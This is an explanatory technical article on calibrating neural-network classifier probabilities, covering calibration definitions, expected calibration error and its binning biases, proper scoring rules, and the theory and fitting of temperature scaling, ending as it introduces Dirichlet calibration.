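# Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration: correcting neural network confidence with labelled validation data

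## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it reports match how often its predictions are correct. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes, and most classifiers built on neural networks also give a probability for every class. If a calibrated network gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 inputs, about 80 of those answers should be right. Modern networks often get fewer right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues proposed Dirichlet calibration in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019). Both methods use labelled examples to correct the probabilities after training.

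*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were somewhat low. Checking calibration requires many similar forecasts, because a single forecast of a 45% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one.

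### From raw scores to a corrected probability

Take a network that sorts photographs into three classes, cat, dog and fox, so that the number of classes k is 3. For each photograph the last layer computes three raw scores, the logits, written z. Suppose they come out as z = (2, 1, 0). A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

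$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.665. Only the differences between logits matter, so (12, 11, 10) would give the same probabilities. The softmax makes the three numbers positive and sum to 1, but it doesn't ensure that 66.5% of the photographs with this confidence show the animal the network predicts.

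Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights, hold out the validation data for choices made after training, and set aside the test data until the end to measure how the finished system performs. To correct a model after training, a developer freezes the weights, runs the network on the validation set, and fits a small function, called the calibration map, that turns the network's probabilities into better ones. The training data are poorly suited to fitting this map because a large network can get nearly all of its training examples right, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and the procedure depends on that assumption.

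### Three notions of calibration

With more than two classes, "the probabilities match the frequencies" can mean several things, and Kull and colleagues complain that earlier authors did not always distinguish between them. Let X be an input, Y its true class, and p̂(X) the vector of k probabilities the network reports.

Confidence calibration concerns only the winning class. Among all inputs on which the highest probability equals c, a share c of the predictions must be right:

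$$P\big(Y = \arg\max \hat{p}(X) \;\big|\; \max \hat{p}(X) = c\big) = c$$

Classwise calibration takes each class i in turn, whether or not it had the highest probability. Among all inputs to which the network gives class i the probability q, a share q must belong to class i:

$$P\big(Y = i \;\big|\; \hat{p}_i(X) = q\big) = q$$

Full multiclass calibration concerns the entire vector. Among all inputs that receive the vector q = (q₁, …, q_k), the classes must occur in exactly those proportions:

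$$P\big(Y = i \;\big|\; \hat{p}(X) = q\big) = q_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

A small case shows how a network can pass the confidence test and fail the classwise one. Suppose it produces only two different vectors on 200 photographs:

| Photographs | Reported (cat, dog, fox) | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 70 cats, 20 dogs, 10 foxes |
| 100 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 40 cats, 50 dogs, 10 foxes |

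The network has a confidence of 0.6 on all 200 photographs and is right on 70 + 50 = 120 of them, or 60%, so it is confidence-calibrated. But 70% of the photographs with a cat probability of 0.6 show cats, while only 50% of those with a dog probability of 0.6 show dogs. The cat probabilities are too low throughout and the dog probabilities are too high, but these errors cancel when we pool the predictions by confidence.

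A real network can pass a test for confidence calibration but fail one for classwise calibration. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Afterwards, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017), but the same kind of test rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for one class were too high in every group of predictions, and those for another class were too low.

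A classifier can also be classwise calibrated without being confidence calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions that satisfy the classwise definition, although those made with confidence 0.4 are right only 7 times out of 20. The classwise check for a class includes every input where the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.4, even when another class scores higher. The confidence check uses only the highest-scoring class for each input. Full multiclass calibration implies both classwise and confidence calibration.

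Confidence calibration is enough for a system that acts only on the top answer and its confidence. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example that needs more. A program reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor will care a good deal about whether the 10% is right, but confidence calibration covers only the 50%.

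Full multiclass calibration is hard to check. Even if the network rounded every probability to a multiple of 0.1, there would be 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten, and most of them would never appear in a test set. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, note that the known estimators of the full error need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, even under smoothness assumptions. People therefore mostly measure confidence and classwise calibration instead.

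### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Even the weaker definitions require pooling predictions, because confidence is a continuous number and two photographs rarely share exactly the same value. The usual tool is the reliability diagram. One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a gap based on three predictions looks as bad as one based on three thousand.

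The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and does take the counts into account. With n predictions in M bins, where bin B_m holds |B_m| of them,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it would also be 0.05 if all 100 predictions in the first bin had been correct.

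For the cats and dogs in the table above, the ECE is zero. To catch such cases Kull and colleagues proposed the classwise ECE, which repeats the calculation for each class's probability and averages over the classes:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,j}|}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_j(B_{m,j}) - \bar{p}_j(B_{m,j})\big|$$

The bins B_{m,j} now group the inputs by their predicted probability of class j. In each bin, p̄ is the average of that probability and ȳ is the share of inputs that belong to class j. In the table, the cat and dog probabilities are off by 0.1 in both rows, and the fox probabilities are exact. The classwise ECE is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.067.

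### Why the number of bins matters

Binning can make the measured calibration error too low or too high. Wide bins can make it too low by hiding miscalibration. If half of the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 78% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins for a recalibrated classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and used finer bins to show that the true error was at least twice that.

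Small samples, by contrast, bias the ECE upward. If a bin holds ten predictions of confidence 0.75, its accuracy can be 0.7 or 0.8 but never 0.75, so the bin contributes a gap of at least 0.05 however good the model is. These gaps cannot cancel because the ECE adds up absolute values. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each, and the error measured with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the same trade-off for models that predict a continuous quantity.

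Of the two errors, the one that makes the estimate too high was usually larger in a test on real classifiers. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers and drew new labels for them from a known calibration map, so that they could compute the true calibration error exactly. The standard estimate with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88% of the draws, and the median estimate was 1.33 times the true error. Most of these classifiers were well calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), and sampling noise affects the estimate most in such cases. The overestimate would be smaller for a badly calibrated model with a large test set.

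Language models that state their confidence as a number mostly use a few round values, which also complicates measuring calibration. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, differs by up to about 13% in relative terms depending on whether 10 or 20 bins are used. The model mostly gives its confidence as 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly can put a large share of the answers in a different bin.

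Better estimators exist, but all of them rely on assumptions. Berta and colleagues prove that calibration error has no unbiased estimator, even for a model that always outputs 0.5 on a two-class problem. If the true frequency is θ, the error is |θ − 0.5|, which is not a polynomial because it has a kink at 0.5. But the expected value of any estimator computed from n yes-or-no labels is a polynomial in θ, so it cannot equal the error for every θ. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a stronger limit for the squared version of the error. When a model's outputs cover an interval around 0.5, every estimator has data distributions on which its average estimate is off by about 0.125, no matter how many examples it uses. In these worst cases, accuracy jumps up and down wildly as confidence changes. When accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, which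 Chatterjee and Barber think is the normal situation, their bin-free measure approaches the true error as the sample grows.

So a single ECE value deserves some suspicion, and comparisons between ECE values deserve more than they usually get. Roelofs and colleagues used the standard binned ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for only 3 of the 10. When they used a variant with equally filled bins and a rule for choosing the number of bins, the choices matched for 7.

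### Scores that also reward telling classes apart

Even if the ECE could be measured perfectly, it would be the wrong thing to rank methods by. Of the 200 photographs in the table, 110 show cats, 70 dogs and 20 foxes. A program that ignores the photograph and always outputs (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) satisfies all three definitions of calibration. Its ECE and classwise ECE are both zero, even though its output can't be used to tell a cat from a dog.

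The standard remedy is to score each prediction against the true label directly, without bins. Two scores dominate. The log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. (It also goes by the names negative log-likelihood and cross-entropy.) The Brier score is the squared distance between the reported vector and the correct answer, coded as a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere:

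$$\text{log-loss} = -\ln p_{\text{true}}, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - y_j)^2$$

For the photograph with probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), a true label of "cat" gives a log-loss of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.18. If the true label is "dog", the scores are 1.41 and 1.02. Lower is better for both. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but the log-loss is infinite if the true class was given probability zero, so a single prediction that gives the true class a probability near zero can dominate the average.

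Both scores are proper. A score is proper if, whenever the classes occur with frequencies q, no report has a better expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if an event happens 70% of the time and the penalty is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, reporting p for the event gives an average penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 2[0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²], which is smallest at p = 0.7.

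A proper score measures calibration and something else besides, and it splits cleanly into the two. Let C be the vector of actual class frequencies among the inputs that received the prediction p. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p - Y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|p - C\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|C - Y\|^2$$

where Y now stands for the true label in its 0-and-1 coding. The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, the loss that remains because inputs of different classes received the same prediction. The log-loss splits in the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) in place of the squared distance.

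On the photographs, the network in the table has a Brier score of 0.54, of which 0.02 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. The constant program has no calibration error, so its Brier score equals its refinement error of 0.565. The Brier score therefore correctly ranks the slightly miscalibrated network above the useless program, while the ECE cannot separate them.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare correction methods. A calibration map's only input is the frozen network's output vector, so it cannot separate two photographs that received the same vector, and it cannot lower the refinement error. It can raise that error by mapping different vectors to the same output. Any fall in a proper score after correction must therefore come from better calibration, and the score also includes any increase in refinement error. Binned ECE does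 not account for such an increase, and ranking by it tends to favour correction methods that also use binning.

### The ideal calibration map

The split also tells us what a perfect correction would look like. It would replace each reported vector q by the class frequencies that actually occur among the inputs receiving q:

$$\mu(q) = \big(P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p}(X) = q),\; \dots,\; P(Y = k \mid \hat{p}(X) = q)\big)$$

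This is the ideal calibration map, which Kull and colleagues call the canonical calibration function. In the example it sends (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The calibration error disappears and the Brier score falls from 0.54 to 0.52, the lowest value that any correction of this network can reach. The same map minimises every proper score. A developer can therefore fit a correction by minimising the log-loss on the validation set, with no bins and no estimate of the ECE, and still be aiming at the right target. (With a restricted family of maps that does not contain the ideal one, the log-loss and the Brier score may settle on different compromises.)

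If a network output only two distinct probability vectors, with a hundred labels for each, we could estimate the calibration map by counting labels. But a real network rarely outputs the same vector twice. Five thousand validation examples typically give five thousand different vectors with one label each, so counting doesn't work. A correction method has to assume a shape for the map and use the labels only to fit its free parameters. Temperature scaling has one parameter, while Dirichlet calibration has k² + k for k classes, or 10,100 for 100 classes.

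## How does temperature scaling work, and why might one number be enough?

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Guo and colleagues proposed it after finding that the more accurate image classifiers of 2017 tended to be overconfident. Their main example uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 45% of the test photographs wrong, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet, a much newer design, got only 28% wrong, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%. The overconfidence surprised Guo and colleagues because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks.

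### Why were the networks of 2017 overconfident?

To look for the cause of miscalibration, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet or widening each layer substantially raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a standard scale during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever learning rate they used. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point that gave the best accuracy. Developers had been using less and less weight decay. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim any of these features caused the miscalibration.

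One proposed explanation for overconfidence is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the training log-loss by raising its confidence in the correct answers. A larger network can raise its confidence further. This extra confidence is justified on the training data, where nearly all the answers are right, but not on new photographs, where more of them are wrong.

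The training record of a 110-layer ResNet fits this account. When Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test error and the test log-loss both dropped at once. After that the log-loss rose again, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. The two can move apart because the error only counts wrong answers, while the log-loss also depends on how confident they were. Suppose that at first the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the 71% of photographs it gets right and 0.1 on the other 29%. The log-loss is then 0.83. If it later gets 73% right, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, the log-loss is 1.87. (The probabilities are invented, and the error rates are those of the experiment.)

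In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) describe this by splitting the log-loss into calibration error and refinement error. They estimated both after each epoch for an 18-layer ResNet and found that the refinement error was still falling after the calibration error had begun to rise. Stopping when the validation log-loss is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimises neither. They recommend stopping when the log-loss *after temperature scaling* is lowest, since a correction can remove calibration error later but can't reduce refinement error. On their image datasets, this gave a lower test log-loss than the usual stopping rule followed by temperature scaling.

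### Are newer networks still overconfident?

Guo and colleagues' diagnosis fits the networks of 2017 but not all later ones. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but neither size nor the amount of pretraining data could explain the large differences between families. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most.

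Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in all three recent designs they tested on ImageNet (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The comparison covers only six networks, which differ in architecture, pretraining data and training technique, so it can't show which of these caused the underconfidence. The pattern also didn't hold when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four medical image datasets, where the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers.

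Results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained one new layer on top of each of 16 frozen image networks to classify satellite images, and the ECE on clean images was only about 0.02. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports mild underconfidence in two networks that classify brain scans. But the general-purpose language models that *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested as content moderators were all substantially overconfident. So a developer has to measure the direction of the error, because it can't be inferred from a network's age or accuracy. Temperature scaling can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence.

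### Dividing the logits by T

For an input with logits z = (z₁, …, z_k), the corrected probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T > 0$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits (4, 2, 0) for cat, dog and fox. Dividing them by T = 1 changes nothing, and the probabilities are (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). At T = 2, the logits become (2, 1, 0) and the probabilities become (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The network still predicts "cat", but with less confidence.

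Temperature scaling raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 1 "cat" is 7.39 times as probable as "dog", and at T = 2 it is 2.72 times as probable, which is the square root of 7.39. A developer who has only the probabilities can therefore apply the method by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T.

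A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and corrects overconfidence, while one below 1 sharpens them. At T = 0.5, the probabilities for the photograph above are (0.982, 0.018, 0.0003). As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 1, unless another class ties with it. As T grows without limit, every class's probability approaches 1/k, which is the lower bound on the confidence at any temperature. At T = 100, the three classes have probabilities of 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327.

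Fitted temperatures vary widely across real systems. They averaged 0.62 for the brain-scan networks, and temperature scaling cut those networks' ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02. For the content moderators in *Safety-Flag*, they ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

### Where the method came from

The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). Treating each class as a state with energy −z gives the formula above. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibrating probabilities, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox. In 1958, Cox tested two-class forecasts by multiplying their logits by a number β, which corresponds to 1/T, and checking whether the best-fitting β differed from 1. The forecast probabilities varied too much if β was below 1 and too little if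 it was above 1. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

In 1999 John Platt published a two-parameter version for support vector machines, classifiers that produce a score but no probability. Platt scaling turns a score z into the probability σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the two-class form of the softmax, and fits a and b to labelled examples. Temperature scaling drops the intercept b and extends the single remaining factor to any number of classes. Researchers had by then also put a temperature into the softmax for distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the softened probabilities of a large one. (It is also the "temperature" setting that controls how a language model generates text, but there the user usually picks the value by hand.)

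### How to fit the temperature

The fitting procedure is short:

1. Train the network as usual, with T = 1, and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on the n validation examples and store the logits z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ⁿ⁾ together with the correct labels y₁, …, yₙ.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log-loss on these examples:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\, \text{softmax}\big(z^{(i)}/T\big)_{y_i}$$

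4. Freeze T, and from then on divide the logits of every new input by it.

The third step takes a fraction of a second, because the network doesn't have to run again and there is only one number to find. It is also an easy problem in a precise sense. In terms of β = 1/T, the log-loss is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ln \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\beta z^{(i)}_j} - \beta z^{(i)}_{y_i}\Big)$$

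and Mattei and Loureiro compute its first two derivatives. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits, where for each example we draw a class at random from the corrected probabilities and look at its logit. A variance is never negative, so L is convex in β: its graph curves upwards everywhere, and it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck.

L is not convex in T itself. As T grows, the log-loss falls to a minimum, then rises and levels off at ln k, the loss for giving every class the same probability. A convex function cannot level off after rising. L still has only one local minimum, so software that searches over T usually finds it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* recommends a simpler method, bisection on β, which computes the slope of L at the midpoint of an interval, keeps the half that contains the minimum, and repeats. In Berta and colleagues' benchmark,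 bisection was faster than four existing implementations and gave an equal or lower test loss.

The first derivative shows what the fitted temperature achieves:

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\text{observed log-loss} - \text{expected log-loss}\big)$$

The observed log-loss uses the real labels. The expected log-loss is the average we would get if the labels were drawn at random from the corrected probabilities. When a network is overconfident, its expected loss is lower than its observed loss. At the temperature that minimises the observed loss, the derivative with respect to temperature is zero, so the two losses are equal.

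A case with a closed-form solution makes this concrete. Suppose there are two classes, that on every validation example the predicted class has a logit 4 higher than the other one, and that 80% of the predictions are right. Uncorrected, the network has a confidence of σ(4) = 0.982 every time. Its expected log-loss is 0.090, but the observed one is 0.818. The best correction must bring the confidence to 0.8, so

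$$\sigma(4/T) = 0.8 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \frac{4}{T} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; T = \frac{4}{\ln 4} = 2.885$$

At this temperature both the expected and the observed log-loss are 0.500.

Equal losses do not guarantee calibration, however. Suppose that half of the examples have a logit gap of 2 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have a gap of 6 and are right 80% of the time. The first half would need T = 2.36 and the second T = 4.33. Minimising the log-loss over all the examples gives T = 3.88, which produces confidences of 0.626 and 0.825. The network is now underconfident on the first half and slightly overconfident on the second, and its ECE is about 0.05. Its average confidence, 0.725, also differs from its average accuracy, 0.75. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative that chooses T so that these two averages agree, but it also adjusts only one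 number, so it could not correct both halves.

The minimum can also lie at one of the extremes. If the network makes no mistakes on the validation set, the log-loss keeps falling as T approaches 0. If the true class's logit is on average no higher than the mean of all the logits, the log-loss keeps falling as T grows. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports something close to the second case in two models that classify images of bowel tissue. The fitted temperature for both was 200, the highest value the search allowed. One model's ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, but its confidence had been nearly the same for every image and remained useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

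### The closest distribution with a given entropy

Mattei and Loureiro set out two further properties that single out temperature scaling from other corrections. One of them concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \ln q_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and its maximum is ln k, when all k classes are equally probable. Raising the temperature raises the entropy unless all the logits are equal. For the photograph with logits (4, 2, 0), the entropy rises from 0.441 at T = 1 to 0.832 at T = 2.

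Many other distributions over cat, dog and fox also have an entropy of 0.832. The theorem states that, of all of them, the one produced by temperature scaling is closest to the network's original prediction p, where closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The proof requires p to have a single most probable class and to give every class a nonzero probability. Another way to reduce confidence is to mix the prediction with the uniform distribution. A mixture that is about 34% uniform gives (0.686, 0.190, 0.123), which also has an entropy of 0.832, but its divergence from the original prediction is 0.185, against 0.160 for temperature scaling. The mixture raises the fox's very low original probability to 0.123, compared with 0.090 under temperature scaling.

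If we know only that a prediction should be less certain by a given amount, temperature scaling is the most conservative way to adjust it. But the theorem assumes that the right entropy is already known, and it applies to one prediction at a time. A single T produces a different entropy for each photograph, and the theorem doesn't imply that these entropies are correct. The result also depends on measuring closeness by this divergence, and other measures generally lead to a different correction.

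Guo and colleagues gave another derivation from entropy that covers the whole validation set at once. It requires the average logit of the true class to equal the average logit expected under the corrected probabilities. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to the validation examples under this condition, temperature scaling has the highest total entropy. A single T applies to every example because one condition yields one parameter, but the derivation doesn't explain why one condition should be enough to describe how a real network errs.

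### The only linear correction that never changes a prediction

Temperature scaling also leaves the predicted class unchanged, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. The network's accuracy therefore stays the same. Guo and colleagues also tested more flexible corrections that multiply the logits by a k-by-k matrix W and add an intercept b, giving softmax(Wz + b). They call this matrix scaling when W is a full matrix, and vector scaling when W is diagonal, so that each class has its own factor.

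Adding a constant to one class's logit, or multiplying that logit by a factor, can change the predicted class. Adding 0.5 to the dog logit turns (0.2, 0, 0), a narrow prediction of cat, into (0.2, 0.5, 0), a prediction of dog. Doubling the dog logit turns (3, 2, 0) into (3, 4, 0), which also changes the prediction from cat to dog. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a correction of the form Wz + b keeps the top class the same for every possible logit vector z, it must be equivalent to temperature scaling.

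The proof uses logit vectors with ties. If all the logits are 0, every class ties for first place, and the classes must still tie after the correction, so all the entries of b are equal. Vectors in which two or three classes tie at 1 and the rest are 0 then show that the off-diagonal entries in each column of W are equal. They also show that the diagonal entry exceeds the others by the same amount β in every column. The corrected logits are therefore βz plus a number that is the same for all classes. Adding that number doesn't change the softmax output, so the result is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

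A developer who wants a more flexible correction must therefore either accept that some predictions may change or use a nonlinear function of the logits, such as a temperature that depends on the input. Mattei and Loureiro conclude that temperature scaling is the better choice for very accurate classifiers, where changing a prediction is more likely to do harm. But if a classifier systematically confuses two classes, some changes could improve its predictions. The theorem doesn't by itself explain why temperature scaling calibrates well, because a method can keep every prediction the same and still leave the probabilities badly wrong.

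Temperature scaling keeps every prediction the same, but with three classes it can change the order of the photographs by confidence. This can't happen with two classes. At T = 1, logits of (10, 9, 0) give a confidence of 0.731 and logits of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.752. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.620 and 0.552, so the order reverses. If a system sends its least confident predictions to a human, temperature scaling can therefore change which ones the human sees.

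### When is one number enough?

There is an idealised case in which one number removes the calibration error completely. Take two equally common classes, and let z be the logit of class 1 minus that of class 2. Suppose z follows a normal distribution with mean m in class 1 and mean −m in class 2, with the same variance s² in both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of class 1 are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{class 1}\mid z)}{P(\text{class 2}\mid z)} = \frac{(z+m)^2 - (z-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,z$$

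The network outputs log-odds of z, but the correct log-odds are z multiplied by 2m/s². Dividing z by a temperature of T = s²/(2m) therefore makes every probability correct. If m = 4 and s = 4, T is 2. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves this result for a linear classifier on this kind of data.

The same calculation shows why one number may not be enough outside this case. If class 1 is nine times as common as class 2, the correct log-odds increase by ln 9, or about 2.2, for every input, so the correction needs an intercept. If the variances differ, the squares no longer cancel and a term in z² remains. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of unequal variances, and in its two-class experiments a correction with a squared term did better than corrections without one. With more than two classes, the correction generally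 needs a full matrix even when the variances are equal.

Real networks need not follow normal distributions, so the practical case for one number rests on experiments. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling did at least as well as vector scaling on most datasets, although vector scaling includes it as a special case. They also found that vector scaling had learned nearly equal factors for the different classes. The log-loss counts errors in every class, so different factors would have lowered it if some classes had needed much more correction than others. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". Minderer and colleagues likewise attribute a large part of it to average overconfidence or underconfidence, which can result, for example, from training for too long.

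No theory yet explains why one number works so well. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the most conservative correction and the only linear one that preserves accuracy, but they write that the reason it performs so well "remains wide open". The experiments also do not rule out smaller errors in particular classes, such as those Kull and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling.

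Temperature scaling cannot correct such errors in the first section's example of 200 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes. Minimising the log-loss on them gives T = 1, which leaves the cat probabilities too low and the dog probabilities too high. No other temperature could help, because the network's two probability vectors contain the same three numbers in a different order, so any T gives them the same confidence. The confidence should be 0.7 for photographs the network classifies as cats and 0.5 for those it classifies as dogs, which requires a correction that can raise the probability of one class and lower that of another.

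## How does Dirichlet calibration work?

Temperature scaling can leave errors in particular classes uncorrected, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network in the first section, a wide ResNet. Kull and colleagues report that this network's predictions at 90% confidence were right only 58% of the time before correction and 88% of the time after temperature scaling. But when the corrected network gave class 2 a probability of 90%, the photograph belonged to class 2 only 76% of the time, so the probabilities for class 2 were too high. (One sentence in the published paper also describes them as too low, which is inconsistent with these figures.) A higher temperature would lower the high probabilities of class 2, but also those of class 4, which were already too low.

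Dirichlet calibration can treat each class, and each pair of classes, differently. It takes the logarithm of each of the k probabilities in the network's output q, multiplies the resulting vector by a k-by-k matrix W, adds an intercept b, and applies the softmax:

$$\hat\mu(q) = \text{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$$

With this correction, 90% of the photographs with a class 2 probability of 90% did belong to class 2.

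Kull and colleagues had four requirements for a family of calibration maps. It had to be flexible enough to express a bias towards one class or between two classes. It had to contain the identity map, which changes nothing, for networks that are already calibrated. Every map in the family had to be the ideal calibration map for some plausible dataset, and the parameters had to be at least somewhat interpretable. The Dirichlet distribution is used to meet the third requirement.

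### Deriving the map

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors. Each draw from it is a vector such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with positive entries that sum to 1. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_k, and its density is

$$f(q) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} q_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$$

where the normaliser B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The average draw is α divided by the sum of its entries. With three classes and α = (1, 1, 1), all vectors are equally likely. With α = (8, 1, 1) the draws average (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is roughly what a fairly confident network might output for photographs of cats. With α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) most draws give nearly all the probability to a single class.

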